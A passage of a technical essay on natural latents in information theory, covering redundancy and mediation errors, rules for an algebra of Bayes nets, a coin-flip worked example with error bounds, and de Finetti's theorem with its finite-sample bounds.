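I(Λ;X1|X2) = U1 + S and I(Λ;X2|X1) = U2 + S.

These sums are the same for every measure that obeys the three equations. If Λ is the pair of readings in the two-bit copy, each error is 1 bit. I_min classifies that bit as synergy and the Gács–Körner measure classifies it as unique, but either way one sensor isn't enough to recover Λ. If both errors are zero and no part is negative, U1, U2 and S must all be zero, so all the information the sensors provide about Λ is redundant.

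The approximate condition also suggests a repair for the Gács–Körner measure. Suppose we allow latents with redundancy errors of up to 0.011 bits instead of requiring exact redunds. In the noisy copy, X1 provides 1 bit about T and now qualifies, because the second sensor leaves only 0.0104 bits of uncertainty about it. In the two-bit copy, the sensors are independent, so a latent within this tolerance can have an entropy of at most 0.022 bits. The relaxed measure gives nearly the desired answer in both cases. But it depends on the chosen tolerance, and it can slightly exceed the information one of the sensors provides about T, so it doesn't yield an exact decomposition.

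### Recovery from chosen groups

The redundancy lattice is useful for natural latents even without a measure of redundancy. If we call Λ a redund over a list of groups of observables when each group determines Λ, the lattice orders these lists. For three observables, strong redundancy is at {1}{2}{3} and weak redundancy is at {12}{13}{23}. The list {1}{23} is between them, where the first observable is enough on its own but the other two have to be combined.

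The requirement gets weaker as we move up the lattice, because adding observables to a group never makes Λ harder to recover. At the top, {123} allows any function of the data. Each function's lowest position in the lattice is the list of the smallest groups that determine it. For the three witnesses who each saw a different pair of coin tosses, the full record's lowest position is {12}{13}{23}.

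This would help compare agents who see different but overlapping data. If a latent is a redund over the agents' sets of observables, all of them can recover it. The mediation condition is still needed to determine whether the latent also explains the dependence in the data.

### Searching for a latent

Since H(Λ|Xi) = H(Λ) − I(Xi;Λ), the deterministic redundancy errors over n observables add up to

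Σ H(Λ|Xi) = nH(Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ).

Among latents with the same entropy, the one with the largest Σ I(Xi;Λ) therefore has the smallest total redundancy error.

The sum also appears in the mediation error, which is

D + I(X;Λ) − Σ I(Xi;Λ),

where X is all the observables together and D is the mediation error of a constant. If Λ is a function of the data, I(X;Λ) equals H(Λ), so the function with the largest sum at a given entropy also has the smallest mediation error at that entropy. Here are three functions of the suits in the original envelope game, each with an entropy of 1 bit. The suits have the numbers 1 to 4, with the red ones first, and D is 1 bit.

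| Latent | Σ I(Xi;Λ) | Total redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the first suit's number is odd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether both numbers are odd or both even | 0 | 2 | 2 |

This suggests searching at a fixed H(Λ) for the function of the data that maximises the sum, then repeating the search at other entropies. For two observables, the sum rule implies that both errors can be zero only if H(Λ) equals the mutual information, so that is the entropy to aim for. If H(Λ) is lower, Λ leaves some of the dependence between the observables unexplained, and if it is higher, Λ contains information that can't be recovered from at least one of them.

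The method guarantees that no other function with the same entropy has a smaller mediation error, but not that the error is small. The guarantee also doesn't cover latents that contain randomness. For example, suppose Λ is 1 when two independent fair bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Its entropy is 0.81 bits and its sum is 0.62 bits. Its mediation error is 0.19 bits, because knowing that the bits aren't both 1 makes them dependent. A biased coin with the same entropy, tossed independently of the bits, has a lower sum of zero, but its mediation error is also zero.

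The method might help replace a stochastic natural latent with a deterministic one. If a function of the data has entropy I(X1,X2;Λ) and shares as much information with each observable as Λ does, then it has the same mediation error as Λ, and its deterministic redundancy errors equal Λ's stochastic ones. But such a function needn't exist. When Λ is the third noisy copy of a bit, the function would need an entropy of 0.62 bits, and no function of the first two copies has that entropy.

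### Three variables in a data set

There is also a test that doesn't require constructing a latent. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest looking through a data set for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. If we treat the third variable as the latent, the three conditions are

I(X1;X2|X3) = 0, I(X3;X1|X2) = 0 and I(X3;X2|X1) = 0.

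The first condition is mediation and the other two are stochastic redundancy, so X3 is a stochastic natural latent over X1 and X2. The conditions are symmetric, so X1 and X2 are each also a natural latent over the other two variables.

Suppose the dealer puts a card of the same colour into a third envelope, choosing its suit with a separate toss. Any one suit reveals the colour, which makes the other two independent, so the three suits pass the test. The next step is to compute what each of the three suits determines, which is the colour. The third suit is only a stochastic latent, because it also contains the result of its own toss.

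Three independent variables also pass the test, but the only thing they jointly determine is a constant, so the test is useful only for variables that depend on one another. The test also finds a latent only if some recorded variable can serve as a proxy for it. A data set with 100 variables has 161,700 triples to check.

With real data the three quantities will rarely be exactly zero, which makes the shared function harder to compute. Lorell's 2026 proof doesn't give a method for finding the deterministic latent, but one could look for it by maximising Σ I(Xi;Λ) at different entropies.

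## Two batches of coin flips: measuring and adding up errors

Any mediator determines any redund, but the proof for the card table assumes that both conditions hold exactly. When they hold only approximately, we need to measure their errors in the same unit and work out how they add up. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin. Carol considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads. She flips the coin 1,000 times, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and computes the median. Then she does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips.

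Let X1 and X2 be the two batches, Λ the bias, and Λ′ the median of the first batch, which is its majority result if we count a 500–500 tie as heads. The flips are independent given the bias, so Λ mediates exactly. Carol can compute Λ′ from X1. If she has only X2, she can guess that Λ′ equals the median of X2, which is very likely to be right unless the coin is nearly fair. Averaged over all biases, the two medians differ about 1.8% of the time, so Λ′ is an approximate redund.

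The median isn't a natural latent, because it mediates badly. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and 2.9 of those bits remain once the median is known. But the theorem only requires Λ′, here the median, to be a redund, so it still implies that the bias nearly determines the median, with the size of the errors determining how closely.

### Diagrams as factorisations

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each diagram corresponds to a product with one factor per variable, which is that variable's probability given its parents. For example, X1 ← Λ → X2 corresponds to

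P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ).

Statisticians usually draw a Bayes net to define a distribution. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, a post from November 2023, instead takes the distribution as given and treats each diagram as a claim about it. A distribution satisfies a diagram when it equals the product of each variable's probability given its parents in the diagram, so the diagram X1 ← Λ → X2 is the mediation condition.

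The arrows don't have to show causes. The diagram X1 → Λ → X2 corresponds to P(X1)P(Λ|X1)P(X2|Λ). This equals P(Λ)P(X1|Λ)P(X2|Λ), the product for X1 ← Λ → X2, because P(X1)P(Λ|X1) = P(Λ)P(X1|Λ). The two diagrams are therefore equivalent as descriptions of the probabilities, even though the first batch of flips doesn't cause the coin's bias. The post gives the example of a widget on an assembly line, where a mistake at one step can lead to mistakes at later ones. We could model the widget by starting with its state after step 3 and working backwards and forwards from there.

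Only the missing arrows in a diagram constrain the distribution. Two batches of flips from unrelated coins also satisfy X1 ← Λ → X2, because P(X1|Λ) can equal P(X1).

When a distribution satisfies a diagram only approximately, the diagram's error is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the product. We can split this error into one term per variable. First, list the variables Y1, ..., Yn in an order that makes every arrow point forwards. Any distribution is the product of the factors P(Yi|Y1, ..., Yi−1), while the diagram replaces each of these with P(Yi|parents of Yi). Comparing the two products factor by factor gives

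error = Σ I(Yi; Y1, ..., Yi−1 | parents of Yi).

Each term is the information that the earlier variables give about Yi beyond what its parents give.

For the mediation diagram, we can use the order Λ, X1, X2. The terms for Λ and X1 are zero because their parents include every earlier variable. The term for X2 is I(X1;X2|Λ), the mediation error. The stochastic redundancy conditions are the chains X1 → X2 → Λ′ and X2 → X1 → Λ′, whose errors are I(Λ′;X1|X2) and I(Λ′;X2|X1).

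Deterministic redundancy needs a less familiar diagram. To express that X determines Y, Wentworth and Lorell write Y ← X → Y, with two copies of Y. We can think of the copies as two variables that are always equal. The diagram claims that they are independent given X, which is possible only if X leaves no uncertainty about Y. The true probability of (x, y, y′) is P(x,y) if y = y′ and zero otherwise, so the error is

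Σ P(x,y) log2 [P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y|x) P(y|x))].

Since P(x,y) = P(x)P(y|x), this simplifies to −Σ P(x,y) log2 P(y|x), which is H(Y|X). The deterministic redundancy error H(Λ′|Xi) is therefore the error of the diagram Λ′ ← Xi → Λ′.

### Four rules

A proof with diagrams starts from diagrams that the distribution satisfies and derives others. The rules for deriving them include a way to track the errors.

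The Frankenstein rule combines diagrams over the same variables. For each variable, we choose one of the diagrams and copy that variable's incoming arrows from it. If the distribution satisfies all the original diagrams, and a single ordering of the variables makes every arrow in those diagrams point forwards, then the distribution also satisfies the new diagram.

To prove this, we use the shared ordering to split each diagram's error into one term per variable. A variable's term depends only on its parents and on which variables come earlier, so each term in the new diagram's error also appears in the error of the diagram we copied that variable's parents from. No term is negative, so the new error is at most the sum of the original errors. If we know the separate terms, we can get a better bound by adding only those we used.

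Without a shared ordering, the rule would imply that any two variables are independent. Every distribution over X1 and X2 satisfies both X1 → X2 and X2 → X1. If we could take the arrows into X1 from the first diagram and the arrows into X2 from the second, we would get a diagram with no arrows, which means X1 and X2 are independent.

The factorisation transfer rule concerns two distributions, P and Q. If Q satisfies a diagram exactly, then P satisfies it with an error of at most D(P‖Q). To prove this, we split D(P‖Q) into one term per variable. Each term is the sum of two parts:

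I(Yi; Y1, ..., Yi−1 | parents of Yi) + the average divergence of P(Yi|parents) from Q(Yi|parents).

The mutual-information parts add up to P's error on the diagram. The remaining parts can't be negative, so P's error is at most D(P‖Q). We don't need to check for a shared ordering because there is only one diagram.

For example, suppose Carol models 1,000 flips as independent tosses of a fair coin, but each flip matches the previous one with probability 0.51. The KL divergence of the true distribution from her model is 0.29 bits, so the flips are independent to within 0.29 bits. If the flips were independent but landed heads 51% of the time, the divergence would again be 0.29 bits, although the error in independence would be zero. The bound can be loose because it also includes errors in the probabilities that don't affect whether the diagram holds.

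The bookkeeping rule covers cases in which one diagram implies another. If every distribution that satisfies diagram G exactly also satisfies diagram G′ exactly, then any distribution's error on G′ is at most its error on G. To prove this for a distribution P, let Q be the product that corresponds to G. Q satisfies G, so it also satisfies G′. By factorisation transfer, P's error on G′ is at most D(P‖Q), which is P's error on G.

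We can therefore add an arrow to a diagram or merge two variables into one without increasing the error, as long as this doesn't create a loop. Reversing arrows, however, can increase the error. The 2023 post originally allowed any reordering within a group of variables that are all joined to one another, but a reader helped find that this was wrong. For instance, B and C form such a group in the chain A → B → C. Reversing the arrow between them gives A → B ← C, which requires A and C to be independent. The reordering is safe if no arrows enter the group from outside.

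The last rule, the dangly bit lemma, applies only to deterministic latents. Suppose X determines Y with error H(Y|X), and some diagram involving X has error ε. If we add a copy of Y to the diagram, with a single arrow from X to the copy, the new diagram's error is at most ε + H(Y|X).

To prove it, let Z be all the other variables in the diagram. The copy of Y adds one term to the error, I(Y;Z|X), which is the information Z gives about Y once X is known. This is at most H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains given X. The copy has no outgoing arrows, so adding it never creates a loop, and we can put it last in the ordering. The lemma is useful for the theorem because Z may already contain another copy of Y.

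### Two proofs of the approximate theorem

We can now prove that a mediator Λ approximately determines a redund Λ′. Begin with the mediation diagram, X1 ← Λ → X2, whose error is I(X1;X2|Λ). By the dangly bit lemma, we can attach a copy of Λ′ to X1, which adds at most H(Λ′|X1) to the error, and another copy to X2, which adds at most H(Λ′|X2). The result is

Λ′ ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ′.

Now remove X1 and X2 by summing over their values. Summing the product for this diagram gives a distribution in which the two copies of Λ′ are independent given Λ, so it satisfies Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′. Removing variables never increases the KL divergence between two distributions. By factorisation transfer, the true distribution therefore satisfies Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′ with at most the total error so far. The error of this diagram is H(Λ′|Λ), so

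H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

If each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the bound is the mediation error plus 2ε_red.

The same result follows from a few inequalities without any diagrams. We first split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), because knowing Λ as well can't increase the uncertainty. For the other term, adding X2 to Λ′ can only increase what the two together reveal about X1, so

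I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2).

The final term is at most H(Λ′|X2), because no variable can reduce the uncertainty about Λ′ by more than the amount that remains once X2 is known. Adding the pieces gives the same bound as before.

The second proof is shorter, but the first shows more clearly where each error comes from. In Wentworth and Lorell's pipe analogy, each step adds its own error.

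### Carol's errors

Two of the three errors are zero for Carol's coin, because the flips are independent given the bias and the first batch determines its own median. The remaining error is H(Λ′|X2), the uncertainty about the first batch's median after seeing the second batch.

The order of the flips doesn't matter, only the numbers of heads, N1 and N2. With a uniform prior on the bias, N2 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 1,000. Given N2, the probability of each value of N1 is

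P(N1|N2) = (1001/2001) × C(1000,N1) × C(1000,N2) / C(2000,N1+N2),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding these probabilities for N1 ≥ 500 gives the probability that the first median is heads.

If the second batch has 500 heads, Carol has almost a full bit of uncertainty about the first median. With 520 heads the uncertainty is about 0.68 bits, with 550 it is 0.09, and with 600 it is close to zero. Wentworth and Lorell used a short program to average over all 1,001 values of N2 and got 0.058 bits.

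They also give a rough check. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Carol is therefore unsure of the median only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of 0.06. She then has roughly one bit of uncertainty, so her average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits. By the same reasoning, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for batches of n flips, so halving it would require batches four times as long.

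The mediation error is zero and the redundancy errors are at most 0.058 bits, so the general bound on H(Λ′|Λ) is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This counts the larger redundancy error twice, although the other one is zero. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to improve the bound by tracking the two errors separately. The inequality with three separate terms gives a bound of 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits.

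The true value is 0.041 bits, the average uncertainty about the first median for someone who knows the bias exactly. This is lower than 0.058 because 1,000 flips give only an estimate of the bias. The improved bound is about 40% too high, and the general bound is nearly three times the true value. For a variable with 1 bit of entropy, even the general bound is small enough to be useful.

### The stochastic version and its third condition

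Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 draft proved a version of the theorem for stochastic latents. It needed a third condition, that the mediator and the redund are independent given the data. The diagram for this condition is Λ ← X → Λ′, where X is all the observables together, and its error is I(Λ;Λ′|X). This error is one bit in the card game where Alice's latent includes a coin toss and Bob's latent combines the result of that toss with a fact about the cards.

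The conclusion is also weaker. The theorem shows only that Λ′ gives almost no further information about the observables once Λ is known, which is the diagram Λ′ → Λ → X with error I(Λ′;X|Λ). A mediator may not determine a stochastic redund, because the redund can contain noise.

For two observables, we can bound this error in much the same way as before. First, split it as

I(Λ′;X|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X2|Λ,X1).

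The second term is at most I(Λ′;Λ,X2|X1), which equals I(Λ′;X2|X1) + I(Λ;Λ′|X). We can bound the first term by the mediation error plus I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2), and then treat that extra term in the same way with the observables swapped. Altogether,

I(Λ′;X|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2) + I(Λ′;X2|X1) + 2I(Λ;Λ′|X).

If the third condition holds exactly, the bound is again the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

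The proof with diagrams needs a further rule, called stitching, which joins a diagram for Λ and X to a diagram for Λ′ and X. The error of the joined diagram is at most the sum of their two errors and the error of the third condition. The proof sketched in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* uses one stitched diagram for each observable and combines them with the Frankenstein rule. With two observables, the simple version of that rule gives a bound of twice the sum of the three errors, which Wentworth and Lorell used in their draft. For Carol's coin, the third condition holds exactly because the median is a function of the flips, and this bound is also 0.12 bits.

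The third condition is needed because the agents' models don't determine how their latents are related. Each agent's model includes only that agent's latent and the observables. Bob can add Alice's latent to his model by adopting her rule P(Λ|X). This fixes how each latent depends on the data, but not whether the two latents are still related once the data are known.

Resampling removes any such connection, because Alice's draw from P(Λ|X) uses new randomness that is independent of Bob's latent. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, so its mediation and redundancy errors don't change.

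Suppose Alice's latent is the actual bias of Carol's coin. After 2,000 flips, resampling replaces it with a random draw from the distribution of the bias given those flips. For a nearly fair coin, the draw typically differs from the actual bias by one or two percentage points. The draw makes the two batches independent just as well as the actual bias does, but it would predict further flips slightly less well.

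The guarantee therefore applies to a latent Alice constructs, which may not be the one she started with. When introducing the September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell called this an "ugly and confusing caveat on everything" in their earlier paper. Deterministic latents avoid the problem even in the approximate case, because I(Λ;Λ′|X) is at most H(Λ′|X), which is at most the deterministic redundancy error.

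### More observables

So far each batch has been a single observable. If Carol treats each of the 2,000 flips as a separate observable, the errors depend on which form of redundancy she uses.

Strong redundancy requires her to recover the median from any single flip. The theorem's bound doesn't grow with the number of observables under this condition, because she can apply it to any two of them and ignore the rest. But if one flip lands heads, the median of a large batch is also heads with a probability of only about 75%, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The bound is then 1.6 bits, which is useless because the median contains at most 1 bit.

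Under weak redundancy, she can use all the flips but one. Let Λ′ now be the median of all 2,000 flips. The missing flip matters only if exactly 999 of the other 1,999 are heads, because it then decides whether the total reaches 1,000. This happens with probability 1/2000 and leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the redundancy error for each flip is about 0.0005 bits.

The difficulty is that the proof has to use the condition once for every flip. It splits the information that the flips give about Λ′, once Λ is known, into one term per observable, and bounds each term by the error of leaving out that observable. For an exact mediator and a function of the data, the result is

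H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ Σ H(Λ′|all observables except Xi).

For 2,000 flips, this is 2,000 × 0.0005, or 1 bit, so the bound is again useless. If the mediator isn't exact, the bound from the same argument may also include its mediation error up to n − 1 times for n observables.

Grouping the flips, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend for die rolls, makes the bound much tighter. The table gives the errors in bits for different groupings of the same 2,000 flips.

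| Number of groups | Flips in each group | Error from leaving out one group | Bound on H(Λ′∣Λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0097 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.0029 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.0005 | 1.0 |

The true value of H(Λ′|Λ) is 0.029 bits however we group the flips. With smaller groups, leaving out one group causes a smaller error, but there are more errors to add, and their sum rises.

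*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* likewise recommends two or three groups. It argues that strong redundancy over two or three variables is enough to show that two agents' latents match, so requiring every observable to reveal the latent is far stronger than necessary. However, mediation between large groups does not constrain the dependence inside each group. A latent can explain everything the two batches share while leaving the flips within a batch dependent on one another.

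### Applying one diagram after another

The four rules add up errors safely because each error compares the true distribution P with a product built from P. Some proofs instead replace P with Q, the product for one diagram, and then use Q's probabilities to build R, the product for another diagram, which replaces Q. It would be convenient if D(P‖R) were always at most a constant times the sum of P's errors on the two diagrams.

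Wentworth and Lorell considered this conjecture after Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in their proof about redrawing a latent. In the discussion under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they report that Lorell numerically refuted the version for arbitrary diagrams. So we can't assume that two small errors stay small when we apply the diagrams one after the other.

For the two redundancy diagrams, however, they proved the conjecture with a constant of 1, with help from a language model. The two replacements are

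Q = P(X) P(Λ|X1) and R = P(X) Q(Λ|X2).

For Carol's coin, Q corresponds to redrawing a latent using only the first batch. To draw from R, we ignore the actual first batch, generate an imaginary one that is plausible given the second batch, and draw the latent from that. The result is

D(P‖R) ≤ I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2).

The proof compares both distributions with S = P(X)P(Λ|X2), in which we redraw the latent using only the second batch. In S and R, the latent depends on the data only through X2, and S agrees with P about how Λ and X2 are related. It follows that

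D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R).

The first term is P's error on one redundancy diagram, I(Λ;X1|X2). The second term is D(S‖R), where S and R come from P and Q by averaging the probabilities of Λ over X1 given X2. Averaging two distributions in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them, so D(S‖R) is at most D(P‖Q), which is P's error on the other redundancy diagram, I(Λ;X2|X1).

This result doesn't repair the earlier theorem, which needed a bound on D(Q‖R), the redundancy error of the redrawn latent itself. Gillen and Harwood's examples rule out such a bound. P can be close to both Q and R while Q is far from R, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

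## An exchangeable sequence: the hidden parameter as a natural latent

Carol's model of her coin included a bias from the start. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that she could have derived one from a simpler assumption, that the order of the flips doesn't matter.

A sequence of observables is exchangeable if changing their order never changes the probability of a result. For three flips, heads-heads-tails must be as likely as heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. An infinite sequence is exchangeable if this holds for every reordering of finitely many terms. Independent flips of one coin are exchangeable, and flips of a coin of unknown bias are too, although they depend on one another.

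De Finetti proved in the 1930s that every infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones behaves like flips of a coin of unknown bias. There is a random number Λ between 0 and 1 such that, given Λ = p, the observables are independent and each is 1 with probability p. If μ is the distribution of Λ, a particular sequence of n results with r ones has probability

P(x1, ..., xn) = ∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n−r) dμ(p).

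Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1955 to observables with values in much more general spaces, where Λ is the whole probability distribution that the observables share. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) describes the geometric idea behind Hewitt and Savage's proof. The exchangeable distributions form a convex set whose extreme points, or corners, are the independent sequences, and every exchangeable distribution is a mixture of them.

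De Finetti's theorem shows that the hidden parameter satisfies the mediation condition. Suppes and Zanotti's hidden variable for a test also satisfies it, but that variable needs a separate value for every possible answer sheet, so the number of values doubles with each added question. De Finetti's parameter is a single number, however many flips there are.

The law of large numbers supplies redundancy. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, combine the two results in one theorem. With probability 1, the share of ones converges to a limit, and this limit is the latent, Λ. The share of ones in any infinite selection of the flips has the same limit. Let X1 be all the odd-numbered flips and X2 all the even-numbered ones. Each half determines Λ, and the halves are independent given Λ, so Λ is an exact natural latent. The zero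 probabilities that an exact natural latent requires are also present, because the two halves have different limits with probability 0.

### Pólya's urn

An urn contains one red and one black ball. At each step we draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. Each red draw makes another red more likely, yet the draws are exchangeable. Red-red-black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red-black-red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The denominators are 2, 3, 4 and so on whatever colours are drawn, and reordering the colours only rearranges the numerators. A sequence with r reds in n draws has probability r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!.

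By de Finetti's theorem, the draws are independent given a hidden number p, even though the urn's setup doesn't include one. We can find the distribution of p from the probability that the first m draws are all red. This probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × m/(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1), and by the theorem it is also the average of p^m. The uniform distribution on [0, 1] has these averages, and no other distribution does, because the averages of all the powers determine a distribution on that interval. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) uses the same fact to prove that μ is unique.

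The urn therefore gives every sequence the same probability as Carol's coin does. The coin's bias is fixed before the first flip, while the urn's composition changes with each draw and gradually settles down. If Alice models some data as coin flips and Bob models them as draws from Pólya's urn, they agree on every prediction, and Alice's bias corresponds to the long-run share of red balls in Bob's model.

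Such cases fit de Finetti's view of his theorem. According to Fortini and Petrone, he regarded exchangeability as a statement about an agent's information, and parameters as a tool for predicting from past observations. When someone draws with replacement from an ordinary urn of unknown composition, the composition is fixed, not random, and the distribution μ describes only what the person knows about it.

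### Finite sequences

The theorem fails for exchangeable sequences that can't be extended forever while staying exchangeable. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and we draw both without replacement. Red-black and black-red each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. If the draws were independent given a hidden p, each with probability p of being red, the probability of two reds would be the average of p². That probability is zero, so p would always have to be 0. But two blacks are also impossible, so p would always have to be 1, which is a contradiction.

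Both conditions on a natural latent still hold for this pair. Each ball's colour determines the other's, so the colour of the first ball is an exact natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit. The pair fails the requirement that the draws have the same distribution given the latent. A shared hidden probability can't produce a negative correlation, such as the one between the two exam questions that students tended not to answer correctly together.

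The failure is small when the observables are a short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence. Suppose we look at k of n observations. If we know the contents of the whole sequence but not its order, the k observations are like balls drawn without replacement from an urn of n. Drawing with replacement would make them independent. The two procedures differ only when a draw with replacement picks the same ball twice, which has probability at most k(k − 1)/(2n).

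Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that the total variation distance between the k observations and some mixture of independent sequences is at most this number. If each observation has c possible values, the distance is also at most ck/n. For ten flips out of 1,000, the two bounds are 0.045 and 0.02. For the two-ball urn, the first bound is 1/2, and no mixture is closer, because independent draws with the same chance of red differ in colour at most half the time. *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* reproduces a proof by David Heath and William Sudderth that derives the infinite theorem from the same comparison by letting n grow.

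Recent versions measure the gap by KL divergence. *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem* (Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2021) gave a bound for zeros and ones. *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (Berta, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis, 2023) improved it with an argument from quantum information theory. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis then found the best possible rate for a fixed number of values, and Gavalakis and colleagues removed all restrictions on the values. The last column gives the bounds for ten fair flips out of 1,000.

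| Possible values of each observation | Bound, in nats (1 nat = 1.44 bits) | Ten flips, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two (2021) | 5k² ln n / (n − k) | 5.0 |
| Finitely or countably many (2023) | k(k − 1) H(X1) / 2(n − k − 1) | 0.046 |
| c | (c − 1)k(k − 1) / 2(n − 1)(n − k + 1) | 0.00007 |
| Any | k(k − 1) / 2(n − k + 1) | 0.066 |

Ye, Bergh and Datta (2026), in *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure*, bound a stricter quantity, the largest factor by which any single outcome can be more likely than in the mixture. For 100 flips out of 1,000, their bound on this factor is 1/(1 − ck/n), or 1.25, compared with 168 for the older bound.

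The bound in the third row comes from comparing draws with and without replacement, and it also limits a mediation error. If the latent is the share of heads among all 1,000 flips, then given that share, each flip lands heads with exactly that probability. The mediation error over the ten flips is therefore the divergence between the two ways of drawing, which is less than 0.0001 bits. The error is this small because the share also counts 990 flips that aren't among the observables.

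### The bias over two batches

Now let X1 and X2 be two batches of n flips of Carol's coin, with every bias equally likely. The bias Λ mediates exactly. Its stochastic redundancy error is what the second batch adds to the first:

I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(Λ;X1).

We therefore need to know how much information n flips give about the bias. All of it is in the number of heads, which is equally likely to be any of n + 1 values and so has an entropy of log2 (n + 1). If we know that the bias is p, the number of heads is roughly normal with variance np(1 − p), which leaves an entropy of about ½ log2 (2πe np(1 − p)). Averaging over p and subtracting gives

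I(Λ; n flips) ≈ ½ log2 n − 0.60 bits.

For 2n flips the same formula gives exactly half a bit more, so the redundancy error tends to half a bit. The information that the batches share is what one batch gives about the bias minus this error, or about ½ log2 n − 1.10 bits. These are the values in bits:

| Flips in each batch | Shared information | Each redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
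| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 | 0.50 |

Both results follow from the precision of the estimate. The uncertainty about the bias after n flips is proportional to 1/√n, so the number of biases Carol can tell apart grows like √n, and the logarithm of that number grows like ½ log2 n. Doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit to this logarithm at any stage.

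The error is zero for two infinite batches, but for finite batches it approaches half a bit as the batches get longer. A finite batch always leaves a next digit of the bias only partly revealed, as with the nearly identical Gaussian measurements. So de Finetti's theorem and the law of large numbers don't guarantee that the bias is a good approximate natural latent when error is measured in bits. Each error does shrink as a fraction of the shared information, from 52% at 10 flips per batch to 13% at 1,000 and 6% at a million.

 

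The logarithmic growth isn't special to coins. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, study the information that the past of a time series gives about its future. When the series allows an observer to learn a model with finitely many parameters, this information grows logarithmically, with a coefficient that counts the parameters. For K parameters and batches of Np past and Nf future observations, *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) gives the growing part as

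(K/2)(log Np + log Nf − log(Np + Nf)).

With equal batches, each parameter contributes half a bit to each redundancy error. A die has five free probabilities, so each redundancy error for its bias is about 2.5 bits. If the future is infinite, the formula reduces to (K/2) log Np, which *Predictive Information* identifies with the information in the data about the underlying model.

A record of 1,000 flips of Carol's coin has an entropy of about 726 bits, but only 3.9 of them help to predict the next 1,000 flips. Bialek and colleagues also consider models with infinitely many parameters, such as smooth curves of unknown shape, where the information grows as a power of n. Each doubling of the data then adds more bits than the last, so the redundancy error grows without limit.

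### One flip at a time

When each flip is a separate observable, the weak redundancy error for a flip is the information it adds about the bias once we know all the others. Together, n flips give about ½ log2 n bits about the bias, so the last flip adds about 1/(2n) nats, or 0.72/n bits. For 2,000 flips, the error is about 0.00036 bits per flip.

The same quantity measures how much better Carol could predict the next flip if she knew the bias. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) derives the general value, p/(2k) nats for p parameters after k observations, and uses it to estimate the number of parameters. For a simulated chain of binary spins with one hidden parameter that changed every 10,000 steps, the estimate from ten past observations was 0.96. When the parameter stayed the same for the entire chain, so that a trained model did not have to infer it from recent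 observations, the estimate fell to 0.07.

Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping the observables into two halves. For the exact bias, this raises the sum of the stochastic errors from 0.72 bits over 2,000 single flips to 1 bit over the two halves. The advice still holds when another agent's mediator is inexact, and for a latent with only a few values, such as Carol's median.

### The exact share of heads

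The share of heads in all 2,000 flips is a very bad latent, even though it is an excellent estimate of the bias. Someone who knows the share knows the total number of heads, and can subtract the heads in the first batch to get the exact number in the second.

The mediation error is 5.1 bits, more than the 3.9 bits that the batches share without any latent. The two batches make up the whole sequence, so subtracting the heads in one batch from the total gives the heads in the other. The share of heads worked well for ten flips out of 1,000 because the number of heads in the other 990 was unknown, which prevented this subtraction. Each redundancy error is 6.1 bits, because one batch doesn't reveal the exact total.

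One remedy is to replace the share with a resampled bias, drawn at random given all the flips. For a nearly fair coin, the draw typically differs from the share by about 0.011, or 22 heads in 2,000. That is enough noise to make the subtraction useless. Like the bias itself, the draw mediates exactly and has redundancy errors of half a bit.

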